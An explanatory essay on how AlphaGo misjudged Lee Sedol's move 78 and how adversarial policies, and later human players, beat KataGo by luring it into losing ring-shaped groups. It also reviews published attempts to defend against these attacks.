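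The search rule helps explain how AlphaGo could overlook the wedge. If all moves gave equally good results, each would get simulations roughly in proportion to the probability the policy network gave it. According to a post in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a Go forum discussion, Hassabis said that AlphaGo gave the wedge a chance of less than 1 in 10,000, so it would get fewer than one in 10,000 simulations. With the published threshold of 40 simulations for adding a position to the search tree, AlphaGo would have needed over 400,000 simulations, or at least one to two minutes at Kim's estimated speed, before it began to examine Black's answers to the wedge in any depth. Good early results would have drawn more simulations to the wedge, as they did with move 37, but the value network and the playouts evidently didn't produce them.

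The low probability can't be the whole explanation. Once the wedge was on the board, AlphaGo could spend all its search time on the replies, yet its estimate of its winning chances stayed at about 70 per cent. The same problem probably recurred deeper in the search tree. The wedge is dangerous only if White follows it up correctly, and if the policy network assigned low probabilities to those follow-ups too, few simulations would have reached the positions where Black was in trouble.

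After move 87, AlphaGo played several moves that looked like blunders. It counted only wins and losses, so a narrow loss was no better than a large one. It may therefore have chosen threats that work only if the opponent fails to answer. But some of its moves also used up its own ko threats, which wouldn't help against any opponent. These moves force a reply, so they may have pushed the loss beyond the depth the search reached.

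On the day of the game, Hassabis said "We're not sure what happened yet", according to Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*. In June 2016 Aja Huang told an audience at a Dutch university that the team had fixed the weakness, which he traced partly to the policy network. The repaired program answered move 78, Lee's wedge, correctly and kept Black's advantage. So Lee won because AlphaGo answered the wedge badly, and the move would not have won against best play. Fixing one position where a program erred doesn't guarantee that it will avoid similar errors elsewhere, as KataGo's developers later found.

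### A program trained only to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial policy solely to beat KataGo. They chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

The adversary had what the researchers call gray-box access. It could enter any position into KataGo's neural network and see the resulting move probabilities and evaluation, but not the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. KataGo also stayed fixed while the adversary learned, so it could not adapt.

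The training resembled AlphaGo Zero's, with two main changes. The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary Go program's search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program does, so it doesn't favor traps that the program itself would avoid.

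The adversary first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, because it would have learned very little from losing every game. It moved on to a stronger version whenever it was winning more than half its games. Later it played the newest network, which was given more search each time the adversary reached a win rate of three quarters.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass, and so end the game, when the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Human players would have agreed that many of the adversary's stones were dead and given KataGo the win. KataGo had trained under the computer rules, yet it lost 99.9 per cent of games when it played without search. The trick failed if KataGo used even a little search or was banned from passing early. Wang and colleagues added the ban and repeated the training.

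The second adversary found a much more serious weakness. It also beat KataGo without the ban, and with enough search to be far stronger than any human:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None, network alone | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this KataGo network is already superhuman with a little over 128 simulations per move. Running it with ten million simulations would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary used 600 simulations per move.

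The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2 per cent of the 57 million used to train KataGo. Its training used 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's, a larger share than for games, because KataGo was searching deeply in the later games. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with about half as much computing, won 94 per cent of its games at 4,096 simulations.

The adversary was otherwise a very weak player. Wang and colleagues let the public play it on the KGS server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat it. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and almost any amateur beats the adversary. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they give each player a single number. A high rating is evidence of how a program does against the kinds of opponents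 it has played, and KataGo had played almost none like this one.

### Groups that form a ring

The adversary won by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group. It placed a small group of its own stones, let KataGo surround them, and then surrounded KataGo's stones from outside. KataGo could usually have saved the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, which had few liberties, but it often played elsewhere, and the adversary captured the whole ring. For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stayed above 99 per cent, and it often collapsed just one move before the capture.

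David Wu, KataGo's creator, has a plausible explanation. To judge whether a group is safe, a network has to count the group's liberties. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, layer by layer, so a count can spread along a chain of stones. On a ring, the count can travel round and start again, because nothing in the network marks where it began. The network could then judge a ring with five liberties to be as safe as a group with ten or fifteen. In a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, Wu wrote that such a method would give the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, so training would do little to change it. He was over 70 per cent confident that this explanation was broadly right.

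More search helped KataGo, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 simulations, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

As the adversary trained against deeper search, its traps took more moves to play out. The capture came on average 6.4 moves after the decisive mistake when KataGo used few simulations, and 8.4 moves after it when KataGo used ten million. The problem resembles the one in game 4, because the search relies on the network to choose which lines to examine and to evaluate them. If the network is confidently wrong about a group, the search uses few simulations on the moves that would expose the error.

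### Winning by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the adversary's game records, then used it without computer help. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available there and had no connection with the research team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

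Pelrine's win over KataGo shows how slowly the plan unfolds. He had placed the inner group by move 36. By move 95 he had reached a position where KataGo's best move was to complete the ring, and by move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of the ring's stones. Throughout the game, Pelrine also had to hold enough territory elsewhere for the capture to be decisive.

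Pelrine even beat the program on KGS after giving it nine handicap stones. Wang and colleagues think that a human professional with that handicap would almost always beat any opponent, human or computer.

Other people soon reproduced the method against several programs, including the Chinese program FineArt. The forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a report that it worked for a player of only 5 kyu, an ordinary club level. The adversary itself did less well against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Those results are still remarkable for a beginner-level player, but well below what Pelrine achieved by understanding the idea and adapting it.

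### Attempts at repair

Wu began to repair KataGo in December 2022. He spent hours hand-picking positions that contained rings, and KataGo then started 0.08 per cent of its self-play training games from them, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new network with 1,600 simulations.

Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the repaired networks, using roughly half the original amount of computation. It won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings. They stopped training only because of a conference deadline. The attack had become harder, since the same effort produced fewer wins than before.

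Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's method of training on chosen positions, which had continued in the meantime. The second was nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. If the ring error came from passing information between neighbouring points, the transformer might avoid it.

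All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries. The last column gives the adversary's total training cost as a share of the defended program's.

| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move for the defended program | Adversary's wins | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Chosen positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
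| Chosen positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Chosen positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

More search still helped the December 2023 network a good deal against the ring attack. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the research team's own summary, reports that the attack's success rate fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations a move. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both of these new attacks to KataGo's training. The May 2024 network nevertheless lost more often to the next ring attack, which used a larger, longer ring.

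In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back. The rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. Wu found that the network's outputs did not change when he changed the rule about repetition. The rule matters in very few positions, and KataGo had apparently learned to ignore it.

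In each round of the arms race, KataGo soon won over 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it was training on, but the next adversary usually found another version of the ring. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4 per cent of its games when the defended program ran 4,096 simulations, so the defence helped against some attacks. But the defended program was also a weaker player, losing 66 per cent of its games against the original, unprotected KataGo.

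The compute figure in the transformer's row is high because the transformer had trained for only a short time and the figure includes all the earlier training of the original adversary. The extra training against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself. With 32,768 simulations a move, the transformer played at about the level of the best humans, so weak play does not explain its defeats. Those defeats are evidence against the idea that convolution alone causes the ring error. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots.

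Wu gave a more detailed reason in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Rings can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with or without an eye, and each side may have any number of liberties. There are too many combinations to cover by hand. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for a network to learn from. Rings are rare in self-play, and an adversary needs to find only one combination that the network gets wrong.

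People generalise to these ring attacks much better than the programs do. An amateur can almost always avert any of them, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness, which a program fails if a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point and reliably win a game the program would otherwise lose. None of the defended programs met this standard.

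It is unclear how vulnerable KataGo is today. The newest network with published attack results dates from May 2024. KataGo's update log lists two strong new networks in March and April 2026 but has no entry on rings. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but that alone probably won't solve the problem. After so many failed repairs, a new search would probably find something, though perhaps with more effort. Shin Jin-seo's two wins in July 2026 are not evidence either way, because he won with a handicap and sound ordinary play.

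### Could Lee have found such a weakness?

AlphaGo may well have had the same blind spot for rings. Its networks were also convolutional, and its value network learned from self-play, where rings would have been rare. Several programs from unrelated teams share the error. Wang and colleagues also report that Timbers and colleagues trained a similar adversary against a faithful copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero, and that it won 65 per cent of games when the copy ran 800 simulations a move.

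But AlphaGo Lee's search might have detected the danger earlier because, unlike all these programs, it used fast playouts to the end of the game. These made up half of each evaluation in the published design, and some would have ended with the ring captured. Nobody outside DeepMind can check, because the company never released the program.

Even if AlphaGo had the weakness, Lee could hardly have found it by the method that worked on KataGo, because the adversary played a million games, about twenty times as many as Lee had played in his life. A few weeks with a copy of AlphaGo probably wouldn't have revealed it either. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo freely since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did. Wu had already noticed that Go programs misjudged ring-shaped groups, but not that an opponent could create them at will.

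Pelrine showed that using a weakness is much easier than finding one. If DeepMind had run such a search on AlphaGo and given Lee the games that beat it, he could presumably have learned the method in time for the match. Ordinary game records would not have been enough, however many he received, because such positions almost never occur in them.

Lee could also win by exploiting a smaller and more ordinary mistake than Pelrine needed, because AlphaGo Lee was far weaker than KataGo and Lee was far stronger than Pelrine. He found one at move 78 without any access to the program. He could not learn from a single game whether AlphaGo would make the same kind of mistake again. Lee had one game left, whereas the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row had four days to try a plan repeatedly against the same program.
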